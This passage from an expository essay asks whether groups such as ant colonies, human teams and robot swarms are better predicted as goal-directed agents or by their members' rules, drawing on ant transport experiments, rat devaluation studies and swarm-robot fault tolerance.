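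At the wall, 14 of the 22 groups reversed their first choice of direction, sometimes just before they would have reached the end. In the cul-de-sac, groups began by moving back and forth along the back wall. The longer they stayed inside, the further they carried the tuna away from the nest. McCreery and colleagues point out that this order makes sense, because a group that immediately backed away from every obstacle would waste time on simple ones. The groups were probably not following a scent trail that other ants had laid round the obstacle. In a separate test, ants took more than 20 minutes to change their routes to avoid a new obstacle, while the longest trial with groups carrying tuna lasted 10.8 minutes.

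As with the flood in the courier example, every model predicts that the group will fail in the trap, so only the way it fails can distinguish between the models. In the 20 trap trials, groups stood still for about 24% of the time, compared with under 2% on open ground, at the wall and in the cul-de-sac. This counts against a strategy of searching forever and, at first sight, looks like giving up.

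The timing does not fit, however. McCreery and colleagues expected trapped groups to behave like groups in the cul-de-sac for at least as long as it takes to escape one, but they slowed down almost immediately. Returning to ground already covered cannot explain the slowdown either, because groups in the cul-de-sac must have done that repeatedly, on paths six times longer than necessary, and they kept going.

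The door shut the group in, but it also shut out the many ants that usually run around the load without carrying anything. McCreery and colleagues suggest that the group may instead have slowed down because it no longer met these ants. If so, the slowdown is weak evidence that the group recognised a trap. The researchers proposed repeating the test with a trap that single ants could enter and leave but a group with a load could not.

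### Sideways swings from rules for open ground

A component-level model has to produce these paths from what each ant does. Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport*, started from a model that they had built earlier for loads carried over open ground. It has two kinds of ant. An *informed* ant has just taken hold of the load, knows where the nest is and pulls towards it. Within tens of seconds she loses track of the direction and becomes *uninformed*. From then on she responds only to the forces she feels through the load, either pulling or lifting it to reduce friction. She switches between the two at these rates:

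lifting to pulling: k × exp(f/F_ind)

pulling to lifting: k × exp(−f/F_ind)

Here k is the rate at which an ant would switch between pulling and lifting if she felt no force. The force she feels is f, which is positive if it points the way she could pull and negative if it points the opposite way. F_ind, the "individuality" of the ants, sets how strong the force must be before she goes along with it. If f equals F_ind, she pulls about 88% of the time. An ant on the opposite side of the load feels the same force as negative and pulls only 12% of the time. The ants in front therefore mostly pull, the ants behind mostly lift, and the load tends to keep moving in the same direction.

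Gelblum and colleagues then tied the load to a fixed point with a thin string. The string acts like a low twig that ants can walk under but their load cannot pass. It has an advantage over a wall because an ant has no simple way to tell the string's tension from the pull of other ants, so the group's movement can change without any ant noticing an obstacle. In the model, they added the string as a physical limit on where the load could go and left the ants' rules unchanged.

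Once the string is taut, the load can move only along an arc. The force along the arc is

F = f₀(n_front − n_back) − G sin θ

where f₀ is the pull of one ant, n_front and n_back are the numbers of uninformed ants pulling on the leading and trailing sides, G is the combined pull of the informed ants, and θ is the angle between the string and the direction of the nest. When the load is directly in line with the nest, θ is zero and the informed ants have no sideways effect. If the load is already moving sideways, the uninformed ants keep it moving. As θ grows, the informed ants pull back harder, but the uninformed ants resist them for a while because the overall force still points forwards. When that force becomes too weak, the ants in front start lifting, the ants behind start pulling, and the load quickly reverses. It then passes the nest direction at speed and swings out on the other side.

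The real load swung in this way. At a barrier with open ends, the same movement takes the load back and forth until it clears one end. The load can turn round without a new ant arriving, which may explain a result that puzzled McCreery and colleagues. Of the 38 sharpest turns at their wall, 12 came as a new ant joined and 9 as the load hit the obstacle, but the other 17 had no visible cause.

Gelblum and colleagues set the model's free parameters by fitting them to the tethered load, including the speed, width and rhythm of its swings. The close match on those features is therefore a fit rather than a prediction, and the experiment was not a strict transfer test. The model's rules carried over unchanged from open ground. To check whether the ants' behaviour had changed, the researchers repeatedly tied and released the same load, keeping the number of carriers and the temperature the same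 from one period to the next. The string made no difference to the parameters. This is good evidence that the ants were following the same rules with the same settings, though it is weaker than predicting the swings from open-ground data alone.

The model did better than fit the swings, because it also predicted what would happen when other things changed. One prediction concerned group size. In a simplified version of the model, swings appear only when the number of uninformed ants exceeds

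N_c = (F_ind/f₀)(2 + g/(kL))

where L is the length of the string and g is the informed ants' pull divided by the drag on the load. More independent ants, with a higher F_ind, need a larger group before they fall into step. Gelblum and colleagues varied the load so that between one and about a hundred ants carried it. With one to three ants, the load wandered at random around the direction of the nest. Regular swings appeared at around five ants, both in the experiments and in simulations of the full model. In one trial, the load changed from wandering to swinging as more ants joined. An agent-level model could say that larger groups are more capable, but it has no members in it from which to work out where the change should come.

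The model also correctly predicted that each swing would take longer on a longer string, in proportion to its length. It further predicted that a large enough group would carry the load in complete circles, even though half of each circle takes the food away from the nest. A string goes slack too easily to test this, so Gelblum and colleagues used a stiff rod 11.5 cm long. A load of 1 cm radius tended to go all the way round, while one of 0.15 cm mostly swung from side to side. Although an agent looking for a way past an obstacle might also go in circles, nobody would have predicted from the goal of getting food home that only large teams would.

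A later experiment, *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025), replaced the informed ant with a robot that nudged the load towards the nest. Groups of intermediate size responded most strongly, as the same kind of model predicts.

### The same outcome from different rules

Tethering the load with a string can also distinguish between two component-level models. In the first, every ant knows roughly where the nest is, and the load follows the average of their pulls. Their errors cancel out, so the tethered load should wobble irregularly around the nest direction, and wobble less as the group grows. In the second, a few ants are informed and many follow, so the load should swing regularly, and swing further as the group grows.

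Carlesso, Stewardson and colleagues (2024), in *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants*, studied how a tree-dwelling Australasian species chooses a direction when carrying food together. In 35 trials using grasshoppers on a 10 cm string, with loads of three weights, they found that weaver ants average their members' pulls. They did not find the leaders and followers seen in crazy ants. Both species get large prey home, so the prediction "the food will reach the nest" fits both equally well, even though their rules for moving it are quite different.

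Their procedure also shows how a judgement about goals can enter an experiment unnoticed. In a second test, where groups had to carry prey out of a corridor, Carlesso and colleagues replaced any colony that failed to move the item within 45 minutes because they considered it unmotivated. This does little harm in a study of which rules the ants follow, but it would remove some of the failures from a test of whether a group reaches its goal.

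### A gap that only single ants can use

*Bi-stability in cooperative transport by ants in the presence of obstacles* (Ron, Pinkoviezky and colleagues, 2018) applies the model of informed and uninformed ants to a barrier with a gap half a centimetre wide. Single ants could walk through the gap, but their load could not. Ants near the load laid scent marks from it to the gap, and newcomers followed them. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* (Fonio, Heyman and colleagues, 2016) reports that such local marks can guide a load efficiently over long distances. At this barrier, however, the marks led each informed ant to pull the load towards a gap too small for it.

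The informed ants' sideways pull builds up gradually as a load on a string moves off centre, but at a gap it reverses almost at full strength as soon as the load goes past. If the uninformed ants have only begun to pull together, this reversal breaks up their effort and the load settles near the gap. If they are already moving fast, they carry the load past and the swing continues. The model therefore predicted two stable kinds of movement, lingering and swinging, with chance fluctuations switching small groups between them.

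Ron and colleagues ran 15 experiments of about an hour each, five with each of three rings. The largest ring, 2 cm in radius, swung back and forth with a fairly regular period. The smallest, 0.5 cm in radius, alternated between swinging and lingering, as predicted. Their simulations used the same settings for the ants' behaviour at all three sizes and changed only the number of ants and the drag on the load.

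The model correctly predicted which loads would linger at the gap, but it did less well on timing. The small ring stayed near the gap for an average of 5.1 seconds at a time in the experiments and 6.8 seconds in the simulations, which Ron and colleagues describe as similar. However, they counted a stay only if it lasted more than 4 seconds, so both averages had to be above 4. Beyond that minimum, the real stays lasted 1.1 seconds and the simulated ones 2.8. The periods of swinging between stays differed far more, averaging 250 seconds in the experiments and about 56,000 in the simulations. In five hours of film, or 18,000 seconds, a group that behaved like the simulation would hardly ever have stopped at the gap, whereas the real groups stopped every few minutes.

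No group could have got its load home in these experiments, either on the string or at the gap, and the ants never reached the corners of the frame that held the barrier. The model's successes are therefore limited to how a group moves when it is blocked. The experiments did not test whether the same rules would get a load out of a cul-de-sac. Ofer Feinerman, whose laboratory developed the model, told CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, that pulling together helps ants roll a load over rocks but would leave them stuck in a cul-de-sac without the knowledge of individual ants.

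### Dead ends in a labyrinth

Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020), in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, measured how much that knowledge adds. They scattered small cubes at random over a board 70 cm long and gave the ants a ring of 1 cm radius to carry across it. Single ants could slip between neighbouring cubes but the ring could not, so clusters of cubes were dead ends only for the load. The ants took less than a minute and a half on average to cross the board without cubes, and were allowed eight minutes when cubes were present.

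Their first model, the pinball model, contains no ants and no plan. It is essentially the ball in the bowl with random pushes added. A ring slides towards the nest as if downhill, and it bounces and rolls off whatever it hits. Gelblum and colleagues fitted the model's three free parameters to loads carried over an empty board, then ran it 200 times through a digital copy of each labyrinth without refitting. Of all the ant experiments described here, this comes closest to a proper transfer test. Their only adjustment was to increase the simulated ring's radius to 1.1 cm, because it had been slipping through gaps that stopped the real one.

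In sparse labyrinths, the pinball model did as well as the ants. Both rolled past isolated cubes, so success there is not evidence of anything more than a steady pull and some noise. When the cubes began to form dead ends, the ants did better than the model. Neither changing the pattern of the model's random pushes nor making them stronger whenever the ring got stuck was enough for it to match the ants.

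Gelblum and colleagues then found that when a load was stuck in a dead end, about 99% of the other ants nearby were within 10 cm of it. Any of them could find a way round, take hold of the load and steer the whole group. The second model therefore gives the ring a sensing range of 10 cm. If the ring moves less than 0.2 cm towards the nest in 3 seconds, it heads for a point within that range on the obstacle's edge from which it can get round. After about 4.5 seconds, it turns towards the nest again.

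Gelblum and colleagues sorted the dead ends into seven bands by depth, meaning the length of the shortest way out from the deepest point. Their counts of dead ends entered and escaped give these rates:

| Depth of dead end | Ants | Pinball model | Pinball model with 10 cm range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three shallowest bands | 178 of 178 (100%) | 93% | 98% |
| Fourth band | 21 of 22 (95%) | 41% | 99% |
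| Three deepest bands | 19 of 28 (68%) | 14% | 87% |

The sensing range accounts for most of the ants' advantage. Over whole labyrinths, the second model was only slightly worse than the ants. Shortening its sensing range made it worse, and lengthening the range made no difference. In the deepest dead ends, the model escaped more often than the ants, although 28 cases are too few to say how much more often. The ants took efficient paths out of dead ends up to about 12 cm deep and much longer paths out of deeper ones. This is roughly the depth at which ants with a sensing range of 10 cm would be expected to have difficulty.

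This second model was a weaker test than the first, because Gelblum and colleagues added the sensing range to explain a gap they had already found. But they took its value from separate trials with a trapped load and did not tune it to the labyrinths. They also supported the explanation with an experiment in which they stopped individual ants from entering a dead end by other routes, and the group explored much less of it. This fits McCreery and colleagues' suspicion that trapped groups slow down because the door shuts out their nestmates.

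The ants solved labyrinths in which the cubes made up to 55% of the board inaccessible to the ring, close to the level of about 60% at which most labyrinths stop having any solution. The group did not need to sense far ahead, since nearly 94% of the dead ends in labyrinths below the 55% mark were less than 10 cm deep. Gelblum and colleagues proved that the sensing range needed for an efficient crossing grows only with the logarithm of the distance. They calculate a range of about 10 cm for ants that forage over 10 metres among obstacles a centimetre across. They acknowledge that this agrees only roughly with the measured range, because the proof leaves a multiplying constant undetermined.

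Sometimes a group climbed over the cubes with its load. Gelblum and colleagues counted these trials as failures, because the ants climbed only when the load was already very stuck. McCreery and colleagues had prevented climbing by coating their Lego with a slippery film. But under an agent-level model whose goal is food in the nest, climbing over is a success by a new route, and the model predicts it when other routes are closed. Neither version of the pinball model could have climbed over the obstacles or removed them. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* found that these ants do remove gravel-sized debris.

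### Ants and people with the same puzzle

Twigs and stones often block loads in nature, so walls and scattered cubes may be new to a group but still pose a familiar kind of problem. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) tested a less familiar problem in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. Ants and people had to move a large T-shaped load through two doorways, and it fitted only if turned and moved in a particular, indirect order. The researchers built the puzzle in several sizes, for single ants, groups of ants, single people and groups of people. The ants' T smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the second doorway. Some groups of people could talk freely. Others had to keep silent, make no gestures and wear masks and glasses, so that they could communicate only by pulling on the load.

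Giancotti summarises the results in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. Very few ants solved the puzzle alone. Groups of about seven ants solved it roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always did, given enough attempts. People working alone solved it in under 13 attempts about 60% of the time. Groups of people managed this about 75% of the time when they could talk, but only about 17% of the time when they couldn't.

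Dreyer and colleagues simulated the ants with much the same rules as before. A newly attached ant pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds and then follows the load's movement, more so in larger groups. The rules don't mention doorways or the shape of the load. According to Giancotti, the simulations closely matched the real ants' performance. In a large group, no single ant can easily change the load's direction, so the load keeps sliding along a wall until it reaches an opening. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory that exists only at the level of the group. Small groups lose direction, wander and repeat their mistakes. The rules that made a tethered load swing can therefore also help a group solve a puzzle with several steps, and they explain why small groups so often fail at it.

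The silent people were similar in some ways. Force sensors on their handles showed that the first few people to pull settled the direction, in effect by majority vote, and everyone else followed. These groups tended to try the most obvious move first, which in this puzzle is usually wrong. The groups that could talk often discussed a move for tens of seconds before making it. Even so, *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, a summary by Feinerman's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute, reports that these talking groups did about as well as their average member and no better than their best.

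All the groups had the same goal and faced the same puzzle, so the difficulty for an agent-level model is estimating each group's ability. A modeller who judged a group by its members would have expected far too little of 80 ants and far too much of a team of silent people. The modeller would have to estimate the ability of the group itself, allowing for its size and how its members can communicate.

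### Arrival, route, time and failure

The models differ in which parts of the behaviour they predicted correctly:

| Model | Arrival | Route | Time | When the group fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the edge until the way to the nest is open (McCreery and colleagues) | Right at the wall, wrong in the cul-de-sac | Missed the reversals at the wall | No prediction | Wrong: groups escaped from the cul-de-sac |
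| Leave the edge only when nearer the nest than before (McCreery and colleagues) | Right for both | Wrong: real paths were much longer | No prediction | Wrong: trapped groups slowed down |
| Informed and uninformed ants on a string (Gelblum and colleagues, 2016) | Impossible | Swings fitted, full circles predicted | Right about the effect of string length | Right: no swings below about five ants |
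| Informed and uninformed ants at a gap (Ron and colleagues) | Impossible | Right about which loads linger | Stays roughly right, swinging spells far too long | Not tested |
| Pinball model (Gelblum and colleagues, 2020) | Right in sparse labyrinths, too rare in denser ones | Too long in denser labyrinths | Right that denser labyrinths take longer to cross | Stuck in dead ends that ants escape |
| Pinball model with 10 cm range (Gelblum and colleagues, 2020) | Nearly right | Nearly right | Compared mainly on path length | Escapes deep dead ends too often |

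A very simple agent-level model could predict that a group will get its load past an obstacle if there is a way, and otherwise will not. It would be right about whether the load got past in all 61 of McCreery and colleagues' trials and at most of the dead ends in the labyrinths, and writing it would require no knowledge of ants. But it doesn't predict how long the load will take, which way it will go or how many ants are needed, and it is wrong about the small groups that could not solve the T puzzle.

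The model of informed and uninformed ants is strongest where the simple agent-level model makes no predictions. Its predictions about group size, string length and complete circles were specific enough to be proved wrong, and they held. In the labyrinths, however, the most accurate model was a single body with a preferred direction, a sensing range and a rule for detours. This model is close to an agent-level one, and it was more accurate than a model of a passive object fitted to the same open-ground data. Neither simulation contained individual ants, so the labyrinths did not test whether the group's goal predicts its behavior better than its members' rules do.

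The comparison between component-level and agent-level models has also been rather uneven. Feinerman is an author of the string, gap, labyrinth and puzzle studies, and his laboratory has refined its component-level model over several years. Nobody has put similar effort into an agent-level model that gives probabilities for routes and times as well as for success.

A dead end would be a good place to compare the agent-level model with a model of individual ants, because the two could give different predictions about removing ants that are not carrying anything. If the group is a single agent that can sense 10 cm in every direction, removing half of those ants should not change how deep a dead end it can escape. If the range is only the distance that individual ants wander, fewer ants should find fewer ways out, and the group should begin to fail in shallower dead ends. The result of keeping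 individual ants out of a dead end already points towards the second prediction. A defender of the agent-level model could reply that removing the ants damages the agent's senses, but would have to say beforehand how much damage to expect.

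## How can pursuit of a goal be told apart from a habit that usually serves it?

The experiments with walls and labyrinths left the goal in place and blocked the way to it. A group can pass such a test out of *habit*, meaning behaviour that a cue sets off regardless of what it will achieve this time. Evolution and training tend to keep habits that serve a goal, so under ordinary conditions a habit looks much like pursuit of the goal. To tell them apart, an experimenter can remove the goal, or make it worthless, while leaving the usual cue in place. In the couriers' case, the laboratory would shut for good but boxes would still wait at the clinic.

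### Making the reward worthless

Animal psychologists call this test *outcome devaluation*. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether they pressed or not. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had worked for, and a control group to dislike the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the rats had worked for sucrose pellets and learned the aversion through injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Adams and Dickinson then gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food. The rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

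Both groups had learned to dislike a food, and the two aversions were about equally strong in a later check, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Withholding the food during the test also matters, because getting a disliked pellet after each press could have weakened a mere habit. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now bad.

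Balleine and colleagues' own experiments show how much this can matter. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. To put half of the rats off the sugar, the researchers injected them with lithium chloride straight afterwards. They injected the other half six hours later, too late to have that effect. In a test without sugar, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first just as much. When sugar was available again, they cut back on both, so a test with the reward present would have hidden the difference between the two actions.

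In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness also cut back on the earlier action in the test without sugar. They apparently had to find out that the sugar had become unpleasant. A group may likewise need a chance to discover that its goal is gone, so if it carries on at first, that does not prove it is acting from habit.

The same action can also switch between habit and goal-directed action. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that keep pressing a lever out of habit for a pellet they would refuse to eat. About 360 rewarded presses can produce such a habit if the lever works throughout a session. When the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, rats still pressed less once the pellet was devalued, even after about 1,054 rewarded presses. The predictability of the pellet seems to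 explain the difference, because a habit formed when every tone brought a pellet but not when only half of them did. Bouton also reports that an unexpected reward or new surroundings can turn a habit back into a goal-directed action. A failed devaluation test is therefore evidence about one behaviour with a particular history, and a group that fails it may still pursue goals in other ways.

### Leaves that harm the colony's food

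A test close to this one has been run on whole ant colonies. Leaf-cutting ants feed leaves to a fungus, which is their main food. In *Avoidance of plants unsuitable for the symbiotic fungus in leaf-cutting ants*, Arenas and Roces (2017) soaked discs of privet leaf in a fungicide that ants cannot detect and gave them to seven subcolonies of about 1,000 workers each. Before the treatment, foragers offered privet and rose took privet 43% of the time. The day after they received the treated leaves, they took untreated privet only 7% of the time. In seven subcolonies given only untreated leaves, the figure went from 34% to 42%.

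The privet in the test was the same as before, and only its history as food for the fungus had changed. Arenas and Roces also removed each loaded ant before it reached the nest, so the colony could learn nothing new from the leaves it carried. An agent-level model in which the goal is a healthy fungus correctly predicts that the colony will stop collecting privet.

A model of individual ants can also predict the colony's change of diet. Arenas and Roces swapped the waste chambers of the two sets of subcolonies, and ants that had never encountered treated leaves began to avoid privet. Foragers shut in a waste chamber for three hours learned to avoid the plant whose remains were in it. Each ant can evidently learn to associate a plant's smell with damaged fungus, and when enough ants have learned this, the colony changes its diet. *Communication or Toxicity* also raises the possibility that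 the fungicide simply poisons the workers, and notes that a study of another leaf-cutting species did not find the same response.

### Clearing the road for a load

In the leaf-cutting colonies, individual ants had learned what to avoid. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, by Ehud Fonio, Danielle Mersch and Ofer Feinerman (2025), describes ants that seem to know much less. While some longhorn crazy ants haul a large piece of food, others remove gravel from the ground ahead of it. The researchers replaced the gravel with beads 1.5 mm wide. In most experiments they pinned the food so that it could turn but not move forward, because a load that pressed on the beads would have smeared them with food and given the ants another reason to pick them up.

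In 25 experiments, researchers recorded ants clearing 292 beads. The ants mostly took beads about 4 cm from the food on the side towards the nest, carried them about 5 cm and dropped them out of the way, which opened a lane towards the nest. The ants probably did not mistake the beads for food, because they carried crumbs all the way home and ignored the beads when no food was present.

The researchers measured the beads' effect by filling a corridor 1 cm wide and 3 cm long with 70 to 75 of them. Single ants could still walk through, but a large load could not pass until the ants had removed most of the beads. The load took a median of 12.8 seconds to pass through an empty corridor and 182.3 seconds through a full one, and clearing took up most of the difference. In a wider passage, the researchers pinned the beads so that ants could not remove them. The load took 53.5 seconds with the beads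 and 16.8 seconds without them, while single ants carrying crumbs took 2.3 seconds with the beads and 2.2 seconds without them. Beads therefore slow the team down but hardly affect an ant walking alone, including the ants that clear them.

The ants also cleared far more beads when the food was large. They removed 259 in four experiments with a single large piece (about 65 per experiment), and only 12 in six experiments with a pile of crumbs of the same food (2 per experiment). An agent-level model in which the group's goal is to get the food home predicts this difference, since ants can carry crumbs home without a cleared road.

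### What starts an ant clearing

In one experiment that Fonio and colleagues coded in detail, only 8 of the 18 ants that cleared beads had touched the food. Nearly all the newcomers that cleared a bead had met fresh scent, but they had not bumped into more ants beforehand than newcomers that left a bead alone. When a crazy ant finds food too big for her to carry, she walks home touching the ground with the tip of her abdomen about 5.5 times a second, leaving pheromone marks that bring other ants to the food.

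Fonio and colleagues examined 155 meetings between an ant and a bead, 72 of which ended with the ant removing it. One researcher chose the cases. Another, who did not know how they had ended, looked for marks that other ants had made within 2 cm of the bead in the two seconds before contact. Of the ants that went on to clear the bead, 97.2% had just met such a mark. This percentage does not measure how often ants that met a mark went on to clear a bead. It is also only a correlation, because the researchers observed the marks without controlling them.

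The marks can explain why crumbs lead to so little clearing. Among ants returning from a large piece of food, 17 of 22 laid marks, compared with 10 of 42 returning from crumbs. In a typical experiment, the number of ants peaked at 130 near the large food and 7 near the crumbs. A bead near the large food was therefore much more likely to have a fresh mark beside it when an ant arrived.

The rule "clear a bead if there is a fresh mark beside it" is still incomplete. In another sample, 167 ants cleared 414 beads, so 247 of the beads (60%) were not an ant's first. Ants no longer needed a mark to clear these later beads, and one ant cleared 64 in a row. A component-level model therefore needs a second rule that keeps some ants clearing once they have started.

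### Clearing with nothing to carry

If marks trigger bead clearing, ants should clear beads wherever marks are plentiful, even with no load to carry. Fonio and colleagues tested this by offering canned tuna oil, which excites the ants but gives them nothing to haul together. About 90% of the ants that reached the oil in the first ten minutes laid marks, and some ants cleared beads.

The researchers measured the marking in this test but not the clearing. In the paper, they report only that ants removed "many beads". The supplement describes the clearing as extensive and shows two frames from one experiment, the second taken after 10.5 minutes, but gives no count. We therefore cannot tell whether marks around oil lead to as much clearing as the same number of marks around a large load. Ants walking through the oil might also have carried some of it onto the beads, a problem that pinning solved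 for solid food. The result shows that ants can clear beads when there is no load to carry, but not how strongly marks alone drive them to do so.

The experiments cover three of the four combinations of load and marks:

| | Fresh marks common | Fresh marks rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Large load** | Goal predicts clearing; trigger predicts clearing. Result: 259 beads in four experiments | Goal predicts clearing; trigger predicts very little. Not tested |
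| **No large load** | Goal predicts no clearing; trigger predicts clearing. Result with tuna oil: clearing, but no count | Goal predicts no clearing; trigger predicts very little. Result with crumbs: 12 beads in six experiments |

Here "goal" means an agent-level model in which the colony can tell whether there is a large load, and "trigger" means a component-level model in which ants start clearing when they meet a fresh mark.

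### Whose goal is it?

Fonio and colleagues conclude that the group's behaviour is goal-directed even though no ant represents the purpose of clearing. They regard the marks as a representation that the colony keeps on the ground. The marks lie along the routes that the load may take, so ants that respond to them clear the right places without knowing why. On this reading, a colony can have a goal that none of its members has. Philosophers disagree about what a group would need in order to represent anything, but experiments can check some consequences of this reading.

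A sceptic can explain all the results without the goal, by proposing that marks trigger clearing. On this account, ants clear a lane towards the nest because they lay marks there, and they clear little around crumbs because they lay few marks there. The trigger also predicts the useless clearing around the oil, which the goal alone does not. Natural selection may have favoured the trigger because heavy marking usually means a large load. That would explain the habit's origin without requiring the colony to be aiming at anything now.

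Other ants make similar mistakes. Harvester ants carry their dead to a refuse pile, and when experimenters daubed live workers with a chemical extract that made them seem dead, nestmates carried them off too. Each time the live ants walked home, their nestmates carried them off again, and this went on for an hour or two.

But clear cases of agents also do useless things when a cue misleads them. A man who hasn't heard that his guests have cancelled still wants to give them dinner when he clears the dining table. If the colony treats heavy marking as a sign of a large load, an agent-level model also predicts clearing around the oil.

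This is a good reply only if the modeller specifies the belief before the test. Suppose that clearing around the oil had a probability of 0.9 under the trigger model. Under an agent-level model in which the colony can tell oil from a large load, the probability might have been 0.1, and the result would favour the trigger model by 9 to 1. Under an agent-level model in which the colony judges the load by the amount of marking, the probability would also have been 0.9, and the result would favour neither model. The result therefore counts only against the model in which the colony knows more than its marks convey. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) make a related point in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, where they say that their own work on whether animals act on beliefs and desires does not assume that a single experiment can definitively falsify a hypothesis.

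### Keeping the marks and changing the goal

The two models also lead to different predictions about what happens when clearing repeatedly serves no purpose. The man will stop clearing the table if he does it every evening and no guests ever come. Experimenters could offer the colony tuna oil surrounded by beads every day for several weeks, without ever providing a load to carry. If ants follow a fixed trigger, they should clear as many beads per fresh mark at the end as at the beginning. If the colony clears beads to help a load through, and can learn, it should clear fewer per fresh mark by the end. The count has to be per mark because the ants might also lose interest in the oil and lay fewer marks.

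If clearing faded over weeks, that would rule out a fixed trigger but not a habit, since habits can also weaken slowly. Shea (2008) describes an immediate and strong response to devaluation as the signature of goal-directed control, whereas the habit system adjusts only after considerable experience of not getting the reward.

An immediate test is harder to run on ants than on rats because the colony makes its own cue, whereas a rat's lever stays in the cage however much the rat values the food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters lowered a food's value by letting mice drink it for 45 minutes before the test. Feeding a colony this way would probably reduce its marking too, and both models would then predict less clearing. The experimenter would have to supply the marks, perhaps with an extract of the pheromone, and keep them equal whether or not the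 colony had eaten its fill.

Another standard test changes what the action achieves. As *The three principles of action* explains, an experimenter might make pressing the lever stop the food, and a rat that presses out of habit will keep pressing. For the ants, the experimenter could compare a pinned load with a series of free ones, since clearing helps a free load get home but not a pinned one. If the ants soon cleared fewer beads per mark around the pinned load, they would be responding to what clearing achieved and not only to the marks.

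An experimenter could use two sites to test whether the colony knows anything that its members don't. Large loads would regularly appear at one site and only oil at the other. The experimenter would then clean both sites, lay identical marks around fresh beads, provide no food, and admit only ants that had never visited either site. The trigger model predicts equal clearing at both. More clearing at the site of the large loads would mean that the newcomers were using information from the colony that was not in the marks, such as cues from nestmates in the nest. If experienced ants were used, the same difference could come from each ant's own memory of the sites, as it could in the leaf-cutting colonies.

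## Does the prediction survive when members fail, are replaced or gain influence?

If one of the couriers does not turn up, the agent-level model predicts that the box will still reach the laboratory. Its arrival is evidence for the model only if the other members *compensate*, meaning that they change what they do because one has failed. The box may also arrive because the group has *spare capacity*, meaning that it had more members than it needed and the rest carry on as before.

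Suppose ten ants are pulling a piece of food that six could move. If an experimenter removes three, the other seven will move it without doing anything new. An agent-level model predicts this, but so does a model that only counts ants and predicts movement whenever at least six are pulling, so a success favours neither. If the experimenter removes five instead, the counting model predicts that the food will stop. The agent-level model predicts that it will still get home, perhaps because other ants join in or cut it up. If the probability of delivery were 0.05 under the counting model and 0.6 under the agent-level model, one delivery would favour the agent-level model by 12 to 1.

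However, when a group compensates for an absent member, a model of the group's goal does not always predict this better than a model of its members. Suppose each courier in a team follows the rule "if nobody has collected the box after ten minutes, ride the next leg yourself". The team would cover for an absent courier, and a model of the couriers' rules would predict this as well as a model of the team's goal.

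### Robots that hold back the swarm

Engineers use counts of this kind to estimate how long a system will keep working. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield applied such a count to a group of ten small robots that travel together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot can detect whether the beacon is shining on it, but not where the beacon is. The robots at the front are lit and shade those behind them. Lit robots keep slightly further from their neighbours than shaded ones do. Any robot that has not had to avoid another for 2.5 seconds turns towards the middle of the group, which it estimates from its neighbours' flashing lights. By following these rules, the group reaches the beacon, but only if at least five robots are working.

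If robots fail independently after an average of M minutes, the chance that at least k out of N are still working after t minutes is

P = Σ C(N, i) × e^(−it/M) × (1 − e^(−t/M))^(N−i), summed from i = k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. Bjerknes and Winfield took M to be eight hours, a figure from a study of other robots. For ten robots of which five must work, the formula gives a 99.5% chance that the swarm still works after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 minutes and 29% after eight hours.

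They then made robots fail on purpose and timed how long the rest took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if the failure did not slow the swarm at all | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but working lights | 879 seconds |
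| Two robots with dead motors but working lights | 1,279 seconds, and only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

Counting healthy robots predicts success in every row, because at least eight remain and five are enough. That prediction was correct for dead robots, which are only obstacles for the others to steer around. The escape relies on spare capacity, because the survivors follow the same rules as before and no robot mends another or takes over its work, although Bjerknes and Winfield call it "self-repair".

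The count was wrong about robots with dead motors. Such a robot keeps flashing, so its neighbours still treat it as part of the group and turn back towards it. Even in the six runs where the swarm reached the beacon despite two of these failures, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones. Bjerknes and Winfield's analysis of the rules had identified this as the most serious kind of failure. An agent-level model whose goal is to reach the beacon does not explain why a robot with dead motors would do more harm than one that is completely dead. A faulty language model in a team might do similar harm if it kept sending messages.

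If spare capacity were all that mattered, larger swarms would be safer. Bjerknes and Winfield calculate that theirs becomes less reliable as it grows. Its speed is proportional to 1/√N, while its diameter is proportional to √N. To escape a failed robot, it has to travel half its diameter on average, which takes

t = (D√N / 2) ÷ (C / √N) = (D / 2C) × N

where C and D are constants for speed and spacing. The 879 seconds that ten robots needed works out at 87.9 seconds per robot, so 40 robots would need about 59 minutes. In that time, each robot has an 11.5% chance of failing, so between four and five of the 40 should fail. Bjerknes and Winfield assume that a swarm can cope with a tenth of its members failing, which would be four, and they put the reliability of a swarm of 40 at only 0.5. This is a rough figure, because every trial used ten robots. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection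 in Swarm Robotic Systems*, likewise says that adding robots cannot solve the problems that partly failed ones cause.

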